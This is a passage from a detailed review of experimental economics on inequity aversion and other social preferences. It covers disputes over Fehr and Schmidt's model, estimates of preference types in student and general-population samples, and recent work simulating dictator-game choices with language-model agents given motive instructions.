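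The model's success with groups also depends on assumptions about what the participants believed. If they had all known how α and β were distributed among them, the model would have predicted that everyone would offer half in the ultimatum game and nobody would contribute to the public good.

These problems do not show up in the averages. When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single α and β to everyone's choices, they got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 in the population Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

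The last row shows the opposite pattern. Far fewer people cooperated than the model predicts, but those with a high β cooperated more than twice as often as the rest. This choice is the most like a dictator's, since the other player has no further move. It also follows a kind act, which should have made people more generous than their β implies, but they were less generous.

The correlations between choices show how little α and β carry over:

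| Other choice | Correlation with α | Correlation with β | Correlation with cooperating after cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Public good contribution | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Cooperating when moving first | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Cooperating after cooperation | 0.19 | 0.34 | |

With 61 people, a correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true value of anything from about −0.1 to 0.4, so β may have a modest effect that this experiment was too small to detect. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the weak correlations, because how a person responded to cooperation was clearly related to all her other choices except which offers she rejected.

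About a third of the participants behaved consistently across these games. Nine people offered half in the ultimatum game, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half of their £10 to the public good. Another 11 did none of these things. Inequity aversion doesn't explain this well. People who cooperate when moving first should have a low α, but the α of the nine cooperators was, if anything, slightly higher than average.

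Blanco and colleagues suggest that the cooperators follow a norm of cooperating and expecting others to do the same. In their view, Fehr and Schmidt's model fits averages because α and β can reflect different motives in different games, such as reciprocity in one and attitudes to risk in another. Someone strongly influenced by one of these motives may not be strongly influenced by another.

### The consequences for Charness and Rabin's model

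Since the basic Charness–Rabin model differs from Fehr and Schmidt's here only in allowing a negative α, Blanco and colleagues count their results against it too. That argument is less convincing, because Charness and Rabin attribute rejected ultimatum offers mainly to reciprocity, which the basic model leaves out. A σ inferred from rejections therefore isn't a fair measure of how someone would treat a passive recipient. A positive σ also can't be measured in the ultimatum game. Nine people accepted every offer, even one of nothing, and some of them may have been glad that the proposer would get £20.

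Adding efficiency to the model would not repair the predictions, as Blanco and colleagues show. Suppose a person also gets γ units of utility for every pound in the total. In a two-person game she behaves exactly like someone with no such concern and the parameters

α′ = (α − γ) / (1 + 2γ) and β′ = (β + γ) / (1 + 2γ).

For example, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.1, she looks like a person with α′ = 0.33 and β′ = 0.29. The β measured in the modified dictator game can therefore include a concern for efficiency. A dictator who chooses (12, 12) over (0, 20) closes a gap of £20 and also raises the total by £4.

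### Binmore and Shaked's criticism

While Blanco and colleagues were testing individuals, other economists were arguing over whether Fehr and Schmidt's theory explained even average behaviour. In 2005 Avner Shaked, an economist at Bonn, emailed a pamphlet attacking the theory to more than 300 game theorists. He and Ken Binmore later wrote a critique in *Experimental economics* (Binmore and Shaked, 2010) that used research on inequity aversion as a case study of what experimenters should do better.

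The longest-running charge was that Fehr and Schmidt had picked their parameters to fit the results they then explained. *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (Shaked, 2006) pointed out that their chosen β of 0.6 suits two of the games they wanted to explain. It is just high enough for the public good game with punishment, and it is below 0.83, as enough people's β must be in the market with competing responders. The correlation they assumed between α and β also suits the public good game, which needs people with high values of both. Shaked argued that a distribution chosen to fit a result can be compatible with it but can't explain it.

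Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed the ultimatum data implied a unique distribution. They had wanted only a first, rough test of whether one distribution could fit several games. This accurately describes what they wrote in 1999, but it doesn't answer Shaked's logical point.

The measured correlation of −0.03 between α and β also counts against Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that the two are correlated. But a β inferred from ultimatum offers, as theirs was, would probably have been correlated with α, because people who demanded more as responders also offered more as proposers.

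Binmore and Shaked also accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters to fit new data. In three later papers on employment and property contracts, Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors replaced the four types of people from 1999 with two: 60 percent with α = β = 0, and 40 percent with α = 2 and β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt answered that this was a simplification, because solving such games with four types would have been very tedious. They added that they had used the same two types in all three papers, which they would hardly have done if they were fitting each game separately.

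The simplification does not change the prediction for the dictator game, where 40 percent of people give half, but it matters a good deal in the ultimatum game. Under the 1999 distribution, a selfish proposer does best to offer a third of the money. With only two types, 60 percent of responders accept any offer and the rest reject offers below 40 percent, so a selfish proposer earns about the same on average by offering 40 percent or almost nothing. Very low offers are rare in real ultimatum games, so the simplified population fits the original evidence less well.

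Binmore and Shaked also objected that the model failed within the contract experiments. If 60 percent of people are selfish and the rest equalize payoffs, the choices at each stage should divide in that proportion, and when they don't, the theory is refuted. Fehr and Schmidt replied that by so strict a standard every theory of social behavior is refuted, and that the model should be judged by averages. In one experiment, an employer offered a wage, a worker chose how hard to work, and the employer then decided whether to pay a bonus:

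| Stage | Predicted average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Effort | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Bonus | 6.2 | 10.4 |

The model predicts wages and effort almost exactly but greatly underestimates the bonus, the stage that most resembles a dictator game. Fehr and Schmidt had a better defense in their theory's prediction that contracts with a voluntary bonus do better than contracts that pay a generous wage in advance. This prediction holds for any distribution of α and β, and the experiment supported it.

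They also acknowledged that the model "does less well in predicting individual behavior." Many employers paid bonuses too small to equalize payoffs, and some paid a bonus for the same effort on one occasion but not on another.

Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behavior with social norms, which the framing of an experiment may trigger. Fehr and Schmidt objected that such an explanation can fit any result. Krupka and Weber's ratings partly solved this problem in 2013.

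Eckel and Gintis (2009) joined the dispute with *Blaming the Messenger*, a general defense of experimental economics. They argued that skepticism should apply to accepting a theory, not to proposing one, and listed many experiments in which people gave up money to help or punish others. This evidence is strong, but it shows only that people aren't purely selfish. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked wrote that they also considered social preferences real and that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims. They denied Fehr and Schmidt's assertion that they had withdrawn earlier criticisms.

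The exchange settled that Fehr and Schmidt's distribution was one of many that would fit the ultimatum data, and that Fehr and Schmidt later used a different one. Both sides agreed that the theory predicts competitive markets no worse than self-interest does. They never agreed on whether matching averages with a chosen distribution counts as an explanation. The Royal Holloway data weaken the case for treating α and β as traits, but leave largely intact Fehr and Schmidt's more modest claim that the model is a useful approximation for groups.

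### Later tests across games

Blanco and colleagues mention one similar experiment, reported in a 2009 working paper by Luke Garrod. Each participant played four games, including a dictator game and an ultimatum game, and neither inequity aversion nor self-interest described most people's behavior well.

*Distributional preferences explain individual behavior across games and time*, by Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues, reports more encouraging results from a larger, varied sample of Danes. The researchers measured the participants' distributional preferences and had them play a public good game and a trust game, in which one player can repay or exploit the other's trust. People who were kind to others when ahead contributed more to the public good and were more often trustworthy. Distributional preferences predicted behavior better than any of 21 other variables.

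This need not contradict the Royal Holloway results, where the correlation between β and contributions was positive but too small to distinguish from chance among 61 people. A large sample can detect a weak relationship, and even the best of 22 predictors may leave most of the variation unexplained.

It may also be unnecessary to measure each person's weights exactly. In an earlier version of their 2018 paper, *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk report that sorting people into three types substantially improved predictions of what individuals did in additional games. Estimating separate parameters for each person added little or nothing.

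## How preference types are distributed in the population (since 2015)

If three types predict almost as well as separate parameters for everybody, economists don't have to choose between using one ρ and σ for the whole population and estimating a new pair for each person. A single pair can fail to describe anyone in the population. Suppose half of a group has σ = 0.3 and would pay to help somebody richer, while the other half has σ = −0.3 and would pay to hurt him. The average is zero, which describes a person who doesn't care what richer people get, even though everybody in the group does care.

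Charness and Rabin's σ of about zero could have come from such a divided group, or from people who are indifferent. Bruhin and colleagues fitted one pair of weights to the choices of 160 students in Zurich and got a ρ of 0.26 and a σ of 0.08. Both weights are positive, so the average student would always want the other person to have more. Yet up to 20 percent of the students paid to reduce the other person's payoff, mostly when they were behind, and those choices count as mistakes in a model with one pair of weights.

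The natural remedy is to sort people into types, as Andreoni and Miller did with their three rules, but the researcher then has to decide which types to look for. Nagore Iriberri and Pedro Rey-Biel, for example, chose four in advance (selfish, social-welfare, inequity-averse and competitive), so even people who fitted none of them were assigned to one.

### Two lists of choices

Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, derived a list of preference types from a few assumptions. He assumes that people have consistent preferences, want more money for themselves when the other person's payoff stays the same, and prefer a larger equal split to a smaller one. His most restrictive assumption is that people's attitude toward the other person's payoff depends only on whether that person gets more or less than they do. This rules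 out, for example, someone who thinks it fair to get 20 percent more than the other person but unfair to get 30 percent more.

A person may want someone richer than herself to have more, want him to have less, or not care, and she may take any of the same three attitudes toward someone poorer. This gives nine types. Kerschbamer included two of them only for completeness, and nobody had discussed them before. These are "kiss-up" people, who help those richer than themselves and ignore those poorer, and "kick-down" people, who hurt those poorer than themselves and ignore those richer.

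The equality equivalence test uses ten choices to identify a person's type. One option always pays the dictator and the recipient 10 euros each. In the first list of five choices, the other option pays the recipient 13 euros and the dictator 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12. In the second list, it pays the recipient 7 euros and the dictator the same five amounts. The unequal option gets better for the dictator from one row to the next, so she should switch to it at most once in each list.

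Take a dictator who refuses (13, 8) but accepts (13, 9). She would give up €1 to raise the recipient's payoff by €3, but she wouldn't give up €2. In Charness and Rabin's model, (13, 8) is worth 8 + 5σ to her and (13, 9) is worth 9 + 4σ, so her σ must be between 0.25 and 0.4. In the second list, (7, 12) is worth 12 − 5ρ, so a dictator who refuses even that has a ρ above 0.4. The other switching points translate in the same way:

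| Dictator's payoff when she first accepts the unequal option | σ, from the list where the recipient gets 13 | ρ, from the list where the recipient gets 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 or more | −2 or less |
| 9 | 0.25 to 0.4 | −2 to −0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.25 | −0.5 to 0 |
| 11 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 12 | −2 to −0.5 | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| Never | Below −2 | Above 0.4 |

The numbers in this table depend on the model's piecewise-linear utility function, but a dictator's type does not. A dictator who accepts (13, 9) must want a richer person to have more, whatever her utility function, because she gives up money to make it happen.

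Kerschbamer ran the test in Innsbruck in 2009 with 96 dictators and 96 recipients. They knew their roles in advance, and the procedure hid each dictator's choices from the experimenters. Four dictators switched back and forth. The other 92 fitted the main types as follows:

| Type | First accepts when the recipient gets 13 | First accepts when the recipient gets 7 | Dictators who fit |
|---|---|---|---|
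| Selfish | At 10 or 11 | At 10 or 11 | 49% |
| Altruistic, including efficiency-minded | At 8, 9 or 10 | At 11, 12 or never | 66% |
| Maximin | At 10 or 11 | At 11, 12 or never | 64% |
| Inequity-averse | At 11, 12 or never | At 11, 12 or never | 24% |
| Envious | At 11, 12 or never | At 10 or 11 | 20% |
| Spiteful | At 11, 12 or never | At 8, 9 or 10 | Under 7% |

The shares add up to far more than 100 percent because many people fit several types. A dictator who first accepts (13, 10) in one list and (7, 11) in the other has been kind only when it cost her nothing, so she could be selfish, altruistic or a maximiner. A pure efficiency-seeker is easier to identify because she would accept the unequal option in every row of the first list, where it always has the larger total, and in no row of the second.

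The steps of €1 also make the selfish category very wide. A dictator is classified as selfish unless she would pay at least €1 to change the recipient's payoff by €3, so someone who would pay at most 30 cents to give a stranger a euro still counts as selfish. Kerschbamer recommends smaller steps, which would narrow the category.

Of the 92 dictators, 87 were at least as kind to the recipient when ahead as when behind, regardless of where these boundaries lie. This supports Charness and Rabin's assumption that σ is no larger than ρ, which inequity aversion also satisfies.

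In a 2014 study that Kerschbamer co-wrote, most people who took the test twice, a week apart, came out as the same type both times. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2021), in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, altered the test to check whether a person's attitude depends only on who is ahead, and found that it generally does.

### Types estimated from the choices themselves

Bruhin and colleagues did not fix the types in advance. In February 2010, they had 200 students in Zurich make 39 choices as dictators. The dictator was always behind the recipient in 13 of these games and always ahead in another 13, and in the remaining 13 her choice determined whether she was ahead or behind. The cost of changing the recipient's payoff varied within each set. The students also played the same games after the other player had made a kind or unkind first move, for a total of 117 choices. In May, 174 of them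 returned and faced the same choices again. The researchers dropped 14 people who switched back and forth too often.

They then estimated a finite mixture model. Such a model assumes that the group contains a few types, each with its own weights, and that the researcher doesn't know who belongs to which. For any type k, the error formula that Charness and Rabin used gives the probability of each choice, and multiplying these gives the probability fₖ of everything that one person chose. If a proportion πₖ of the group belongs to type k, the probability of her choices is

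π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + π₃f₃.

A computer searches for the weights and proportions that make everybody's choices as probable as possible. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular person belongs to type k:

πₖfₖ / (π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + π₃f₃).

Three types fitted best. (The share and the weights come from February, with the May figures in brackets.)

| Type | Share | Weight when ahead (ρ) | Weight when behind (σ) |
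|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% (36%) | 0.46 (0.49) | 0.16 (0.19) |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% (54%) | 0.13 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Averse to being behind | 12% (10%) | −0.15 (−0.05) | −0.44 (−0.33) |

In one of the games used to sort students into types, a student chooses between (190, 1010) and (470, 730). Before any of her choices are observed, the probability that she is strongly altruistic is 40 percent. By the February estimates, a strongly altruistic student chooses (470, 730) about 41 percent of the time, one who is averse to being behind about 5 percent of the time, and a moderately altruistic one almost never. If she chooses it, the probability that she is strongly altruistic rises to 96 percent. If she keeps the 1010, it falls only to 29 percent, because many strongly altruistic students do the same. After 117 choices, the probabilities for almost everyone were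 close to 0 or 1.

The number of types is the least certain part of the method, since no standard statistical test can determine it. Bruhin and colleagues compared models with two, three and four types and chose the three-type model, which sorted people most cleanly. The two-type model had no separate group for people who dislike being behind. The four-type model split the moderate altruists into two groups whose weights changed considerably between February and May, which suggests that the split was partly noise.

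In money terms, these weights mean that strong altruists would pay up to 86 cents to give a poorer person a dollar and 19 cents to give a richer person one. Moderate altruists would pay up to 15 and 7 cents. The paper gives the third type's price for taking a dollar from a richer person as 78 cents, which seems to be a slip. With σ = −0.44, people of this type put a weight of 1.44 on their own money and −0.44 on the recipient's, so they would pay up to 0.44/1.44 of a dollar, or about 30 cents.

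### Selfish people and inequity-averse people go missing

Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type in their Zurich sample and conclude that pure selfishness is the exception. Their simulations show that the method would have detected a selfish type if there had been one. But half of the sample, the moderate altruists, would give up only a few cents to raise someone else's payoff by a dollar, so they would keep everything in an ordinary dictator game. They would count as possibly selfish on Kerschbamer's coarser lists. Iriberri and Rey-Biel classed 44 percent of their participants as selfish in one experiment and 54 percent in another, close to the share of moderate altruists in Zurich. The studies differ mostly in what they call people who help others only when it costs them little.

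Even the strong altruist type has a ρ below one half, so the three-type model predicts that strong altruists, like the other types, would keep all of $10 unless they made a mistake. Most real dictators give some away. Some individual strong altruists have a ρ above one half, but the model still predicts behavior poorly in the dictator game that started this literature.

The absence of an inequity-averse type is more surprising, but the design may partly explain it, because none of the games had an option with equal payoffs. In a 2001 ultimatum experiment by Werner Güth, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, 71 percent of proposers chose an exactly equal split, but when a nearly equal split replaced it, 33 percent chose that option.

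Using their own categories, Bruhin and colleagues classified about 30 percent of Kerschbamer's Innsbruck dictators as moderately altruistic, 32 percent as strongly altruistic and 5 percent as averse to being behind. They call the relative proportions remarkably similar to their own. But these categories cover only two-thirds of the dictators. Another 20 percent or so fitted some degree of inequity aversion, and those dictators did have an option with equal payoffs in every choice.

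### Stability and prediction

Three months later, 121 of the 160 students (76 percent) were still in the same type. If the researchers had shuffled the labels at random, about 41 percent would have matched, so type membership is fairly stable. It is much less stable among people averse to being behind, where 9 of the 19 kept their label.

Blanco and colleagues had found that a person's α and β say little about what she does in most other games, so prediction was the harder test. The Zurich students also played ten trust games. In each, the other player could trust the student, who then either kept 1200 and left him nothing or paid a cost to give him 900. The cost ranged from 0 to 900. In two further games, students could spend 10, 20 or 30 points to raise or lower the other player's payoff by ten times as much, after seeing whether he had treated them well. The table shows how much of the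 variation in choices the researchers could explain:

| Information used | Trust games | Reward and punishment games |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, ability and background | 6% | 4% |
| The same, plus predictions from the three types | 35% | 27% |
| The same, plus predictions from each person's own weights | 34% | 25% |
| The same, plus both predictions | 37% | 30% |

Knowing a person's own weights as well as her type barely improves predictions, probably because individual estimates are noisy. The jump from 6 to 35 percent overstates the advantage of types over background variables, though, because only the type-based predictions accounted for the cost of being trustworthy in each game. Any sensible model that included this cost would predict that fewer people are trustworthy at a cost of 900 than at 0.

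In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) found the same three types of people in each of four data sets: inequity-averse, altruistic and predominantly selfish. A model with these three types predicted new choices substantially better than a model that gives everyone the same average preferences, and as well as one that gives each person their own.

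Some predictions based on the Zurich types were clearly wrong. Students averse to being behind were predicted never to repay trust, but at low and medium costs they did so about as often as the moderate altruists. Neither group of altruists was predicted to punish anyone, yet both punished players who had taken 900 and left them 300 when each could have had 600. Reciprocity seems to become stronger when the unfairness is obvious, and a fixed weight on it, estimated in other games, doesn't capture this.

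### Beyond students

Almost all of these people were students. Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest had already studied a representative sample of the Dutch population in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (2008). According to the paper's supplement, 1,213 people took part, about 700 in an ultimatum game and 500 in a dictator game. Bellemare and colleagues also asked ultimatum proposers how likely they thought responders were to accept each offer. This let them distinguish proposers who offer half because they like equality from those who offer half because they fear rejection. A model that used these stated beliefs predicted choices much better than one that assumed proposers knew the true odds.

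Bellemare and colleagues found that young and highly educated people disliked inequality less than others did. They also found that the dislike of being behind grows more and more slowly as the gap widens, which Fehr and Schmidt's basic formula doesn't allow.

Their model did not allow for altruists or purely selfish people, as Bruhin and colleagues point out, so it may overstate how common inequity aversion is. But later studies that did allow for them found the same contrast. Kerschbamer and Daniel Müller gave the equality equivalence test to 3,500 people in the German Internet Panel and found that about two-thirds were inequity-averse, compared with at most 24 percent in Innsbruck.

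To compare students with the general population, Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *The Missing Type*, gave the same twelve tasks to a main sample of 815 Swiss adults, representative by age, gender and region, and to 65 students in Zurich. Each task had seven options, ordered from the highest payoff for the dictator to the lowest, with equal payoffs in the middle. In some tasks she could give up money to raise the recipient's payoff, and in others to lower it. For example, she might choose between 8 for herself and 12 for the recipient, or 6 for each. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula she prefers the equal payoffs if α is above 0.5, whereas no one with social-welfare preferences would choose them.

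The researchers first looked at each person's most common choice in both kinds of task. The adults clustered into three groups. Some equalized payoffs even when this made both people poorer, some gave to poorer people but wouldn't pay to take money from richer ones, and some took the most money for themselves. The students clustered into only two groups. If they had resembled the adults, 20 to 30 of them would have equalized in both kinds of task, but only one did.

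A clustering algorithm gave the same picture. It puts each person in the group whose typical choices are closest to hers and starts a new group when she is too far from all the existing ones, so the researchers didn't have to decide how many types there are. The next table sets their shares beside those from the earlier studies that put each person in a single type:

| Participants | Selfish | Altruistic or social-welfare | Inequity-averse | Competitive or averse to being behind |
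|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2011 | 44% | 22% | 25% | 10% |
| Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2013 | 54% | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 160 students (Bruhin and colleagues) | None | 88% | None | 12% |
| 65 students (Epper and colleagues) | 55% | 45% | None | None |
| 815 Swiss adults (Epper and colleagues) | 15% | 34% | 51% | None |

The two Zurich student samples are probably quite similar, even though the shares classified as selfish look completely different. A moderate altruist who gives only when it is very cheap will usually take the most money in Epper and colleagues' tasks, so the algorithm classifies her as selfish.

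Age was a particularly strong predictor of inequity aversion. Older people disliked both being ahead and being behind more than younger people did. Young people with more education disliked inequality even less, and students hardly minded being behind. Income didn't seem to matter.

These results are in some tension with findings from the earlier dispute over Engelmann and Strobel's games. More than half of the students outside economics chose the most equal payoffs in game P, and age made no noticeable difference. One explanation is that equality cost the dictator nothing in game P, whereas Epper and colleagues made people pay for it. Many students may dislike inequality enough to choose equality when it is free, but not enough to pay for it.

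The 51 percent may also be a little too high. Equal payoffs were always the middle option, so a bored participant who kept picking the middle would look inequity-averse, and members of a general panel may be more prone to this than students in a laboratory. But this seems unlikely to account for half the population, and the German figure comes from a test with only two options per choice, which leaves no middle option.

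### The average α and β

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's parameters from 40 articles. The average α, which measures dislike of being behind, was 0.467, and the average β, which measures dislike of being ahead, was 0.331. The average person therefore probably dislikes being behind more than being ahead. This is not certain, because the true average of α has a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.302 and 0.642, a range that includes 0.331. In an earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, based on 85 estimates from 26 articles, the averages were 0.426 for α and 0.290 for β.

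The pooled β is very close to the average in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, but the pooled α is only a little over half their average.

A hypothetical person with the average parameters also explains little of how people behave. With a β of 0.331, she would give nothing in an ordinary dictator game, though most people give something. With an α of 0.467, she would reject ultimatum offers below about 24 percent of the total and accept any above that, so a proposer who knew this would never need to offer half.

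The positive α is harder to reconcile with the choices in Zurich, where the average student put a small positive weight on richer people's payoffs. Part of the difference must come from the games, because an α inferred from rejected ultimatum offers includes reciprocity, which Bruhin and colleagues estimated separately. The meta-analysis also covers only studies that used Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which researchers are presumably more likely to choose if they expect people to dislike inequality.

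### A review by former opponents

Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who each co-wrote one of the two main rival models, reviewed the field together in *Social Preferences* (*Journal of Economic Literature*, 2025). They conclude that a large majority of people have some sort of social preferences and that a minority are purely self-interested.

Both men had believed this since at least 2002, so it does little to settle their disagreement over whether people want those richer than themselves to have more or less. The studies of types do more to reconcile their positions, because they find that each model describes a different part of the population. About half of Swiss adults pay to reduce what richer people have, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies. Another third help poorer people but neither help nor hurt richer ones, which is close to Charness and Rabin's estimates of ρ = 0.42 and σ of about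 zero.

Students took part in most of the early ultimatum experiments, and they often rejected low offers. If students really have almost no aversion to being behind, that aversion can't explain the rejections. Reciprocity is the obvious alternative, in which case Charness and Rabin were right about that too.

Charness and Rabin's emphasis on efficiency has less support. The adults whom Epper and colleagues call altruistic typically gave until payoffs were equal and then stopped. Strong altruists in Zurich were willing to pay to help richer people, but at less than a quarter of the price they would pay to help poorer people.

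Beyond the weights on two payoffs, Fehr and Charness review how people's willingness to share depends on whether inequality comes from merit or luck and on whether everybody had the same opportunities. They also cover reciprocity, the wish not to disappoint others' expectations, and the wish to look good to others and to oneself. They connect these motives to work morale when wages are unequal, resistance to wage cuts and the politics of redistribution. They add that many important questions remain open.

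Some dictators would rather not know what their choice does to the recipient, and the wish to look good to themselves may explain why. In *Corrigendum to "Social Preferences"*, Fehr (2025) revisits the review's discussion of this behavior and endorses a 2017 theory by Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele. They assume that a weakly altruistic person cares what her choices reveal about her. If she learns that the selfish option hurts the recipient and takes it anyway, she has to think of herself as selfish. If she never finds out, she can take the money and keep a reasonably good opinion of herself. She therefore chooses differently in the two cases, even though she puts the same weight on the recipient's payoff.

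## Language-model agents given the three motives (since 2023)

Since 2023, economists have also had language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, make the dictator's choices. They tell the model in plain English which motives to act on, show it the payoffs, and compare its choices with those of human dictators.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, propose giving a language model certain goals and seeing what it does, much as economists work out what a perfectly rational person with those goals would do. The model may behave more like a real person because it has learned from vast amounts of text in which people bargain, shop and argue about what is fair. Their first draft, from 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-3, and they have since moved to newer models. Their experiments took minutes and cost next to nothing, so they see simulation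 as a cheap way to try out an experiment before running it with people. They don't expect it to replace human participants.

### Agents with a single motive

One of their five experiments uses six of Charness and Rabin's seven dictator games, leaving out the second run of the choice between (400, 400) and (750, 375). The models, all from 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model made every choice 100 times.

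Without instructions, Llama tended to choose the selfish option and the other three tended to choose the larger total payoff. None resembled the human dictators, who were divided in five of the six games.

The researchers then gave the models one of three instructions:

- Efficiency: "You only care about the total payoff of both players"
- Self-interest: "You only care about your own payoff"
- Inequity aversion: "You only care about fairness between players"

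A model with such an instruction is called an agent. The instructions settle nearly all of the choices:

| Choice | People who took the second option | Efficiency agent | Selfish agent | Fairness agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 400) | 69% | Second | Either | First |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | 48% | Second | First | First |
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | 0% | First | First | Second |
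| (300, 600) or (700, 500) | 33% | Second | First | Second |
| (200, 700) or (600, 600) | 73% | Second | First | Second |
| (0, 800) or (400, 400) | 22% | Either | First | Second |

With few exceptions, the agents chose as the table implies. The exceptions included the fairness agents run on DeepSeek and Llama, which did not choose (0, 0) over (800, 200). Horton and colleagues count this as not following the instruction, but "fairness" is less precise than "inequity aversion", and many people would deny that destroying 1,000 units is fair.

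Charness and Rabin wrote that the role of inequality reduction "has been exaggerated" and argued instead for a concern for the worst-off. An agent told to care only about the lowest payoff would choose like the fairness agent in four of the six games. In the other two, it would choose (800, 200) over (0, 0), as all 36 people did, and would be indifferent between (400, 400) and (750, 400). If it broke that tie in favor of equal payoffs, it would fit the human choices at least as well as the fairness agent does. Without such an agent, the simulations don't test the theory that the games were designed to support.

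### Mixing the agents

No single agent behaves like a group of people, so Horton and colleagues looked for the best mixture. Suppose a group contains a proportion w₁ of efficiency agents, w₂ of selfish agents and w₃ of fairness agents, and that these choose the first option in some game with frequencies e, s and f. The group as a whole should then choose it with frequency

w₁e + w₂s + w₃f.

For each model, the researchers chose the mixture of agents that minimized the squared differences from the human frequencies across the six games. For Claude and DeepSeek, the mixture was 44 percent efficiency agents and 56 percent selfish ones, and for Llama it was 49 and 51 percent. Only GPT-4o's mixture included fairness agents, with 10 percent fairness, 37 percent efficiency and 53 percent selfish agents.

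The researchers then tested these mixtures on Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, in which one player either accepts a fixed pair of payoffs or lets the other player choose between two other pairs. They drew 100 agents from each mixture and had each agent play both roles. The mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without instructions. These correspond to typical errors of about 31 and 43 percentage points, respectively.

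That is a large improvement, but the uninstructed model was a poor baseline. Predicting that half of people would choose each option, which requires no knowledge of the games, would have given a mean squared error of about 0.08 in the 20 two-stage games, slightly better than the mixtures. An uninstructed model that nearly always gives the same answer is badly wrong whenever most people choose the other option. Any mixture whose agents disagree will make predictions closer to an even split and do better, whether or not people have the motives in the instructions.

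In the last three games in the table, only selfish agents choose the first option, at least if efficiency agents break their tie as GPT-4o's did. Any mixture, whatever its proportions, therefore predicts the same split in all three. GPT-4o's mixture predicts that 47 percent will take the second option each time, but 33, 73 and 22 percent of people did. People are much more willing to give up 100 than 400 to raise someone else's payoff by 400, and an agent with a single motive never makes such a trade-off.

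### A figure that doesn't match

Horton and colleagues list six human frequencies that they tried to match, and five agree with Charness and Rabin's table. The sixth has 68 percent of people choosing (400, 400) over (750, 400), but the figure in the original table is 31 percent.

Swapped options do not seem to explain the figure. Horton and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's efficiency agents never chose the first option in this game, so that option must be the one with the smaller total. A swap would bring the figure close to the 69 percent of original dictators who chose (750, 400), but it would still be off by a point.

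The error could matter a great deal, because this game gives the strongest evidence for inequity aversion in the whole set. If two-thirds of people really refused to let the other person have 350 more for free, the mixtures ought to contain many more fairness agents. Fortunately, anyone can recalculate the proportions. Assume that the agents follow the table above and that efficiency agents always choose (400, 400) over (0, 800), as GPT-4o's did. The one thing left to guess is what selfish agents do when they get 400 either way. The cells below give the best percentages of efficiency, selfish and fairness agents, in that order:

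| How often selfish agents choose (400, 400) over (750, 400) | If 31% of people did | If 68% of people did |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37, 53, 10 | 27, 50, 23 |
| Half the time | 44, 56, 0 | 32, 57, 12 |
| Always | 49, 51, 0 | 41, 58, 1 |

The middle column matches the published mixtures for all four models to the percentage point. The last column matches none of them and always includes some fairness agents. The 68 percent is therefore almost certainly a misprint that did not affect the published proportions.

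The recalculation also shows that the zero weight on inequity aversion means little. The mixture has to account for the 31 percent of people who chose (400, 400). If selfish agents, who are indifferent between the two options, choose it half the time, they account for nearly all of that share and the mixture needs no fairness agents. If they never choose it, only fairness agents can account for it. Whether inequity aversion gets 10 percent of the weight or none may therefore depend on how a language model breaks a tie rather than on how many people dislike inequality.

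### Agents with all three motives

One remedy is to give each agent several motives at once, as Manning and Horton (2026) did in *General Social Agents*, using GPT-4o and the same six games. They attribute the three motives to Charness and Rabin, so they too leave out concern for the worst-off.

The instructions rate each agent from 1 to 10 on efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion. An efficiency level of 10 means that the agent strongly prioritizes the combined payoff, and a level of 1 means that it doesn't care about it. Each group has three agents, so there are nine numbers to choose.

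The researchers began with five groups picked at random and had each agent answer every game 30 times. A search procedure called Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next, then tested 15 more groups. The best of the 20 was this one:

| Agent | Efficiency | Self-interest | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 10 | 2 |

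The third agent is plainly selfish. The other two are harder to match to real people. The first cares intensely about both its own money and fairness, which conflict in most of these games, and the second hardly cares about anything, including its own payoff. The search tried 20 of about 167 million possible groups, so it may well have missed very different ones that fit equally well.

Manning and Horton measure the average gap between the proportion of agents and the proportion of people choosing an option, so an error of 0.20 means 20 percentage points. The last column shows how someone would do by predicting an even split every time:

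| Games | GPT-4o without instructions | The three agents | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games, used in the search | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

(The 0.42 is further evidence of the misprint. A dictator who always chose the larger total would miss by 0.42 on average if 31 percent of people chose (400, 400) over (750, 400), but by 0.49 if 68 percent did.)

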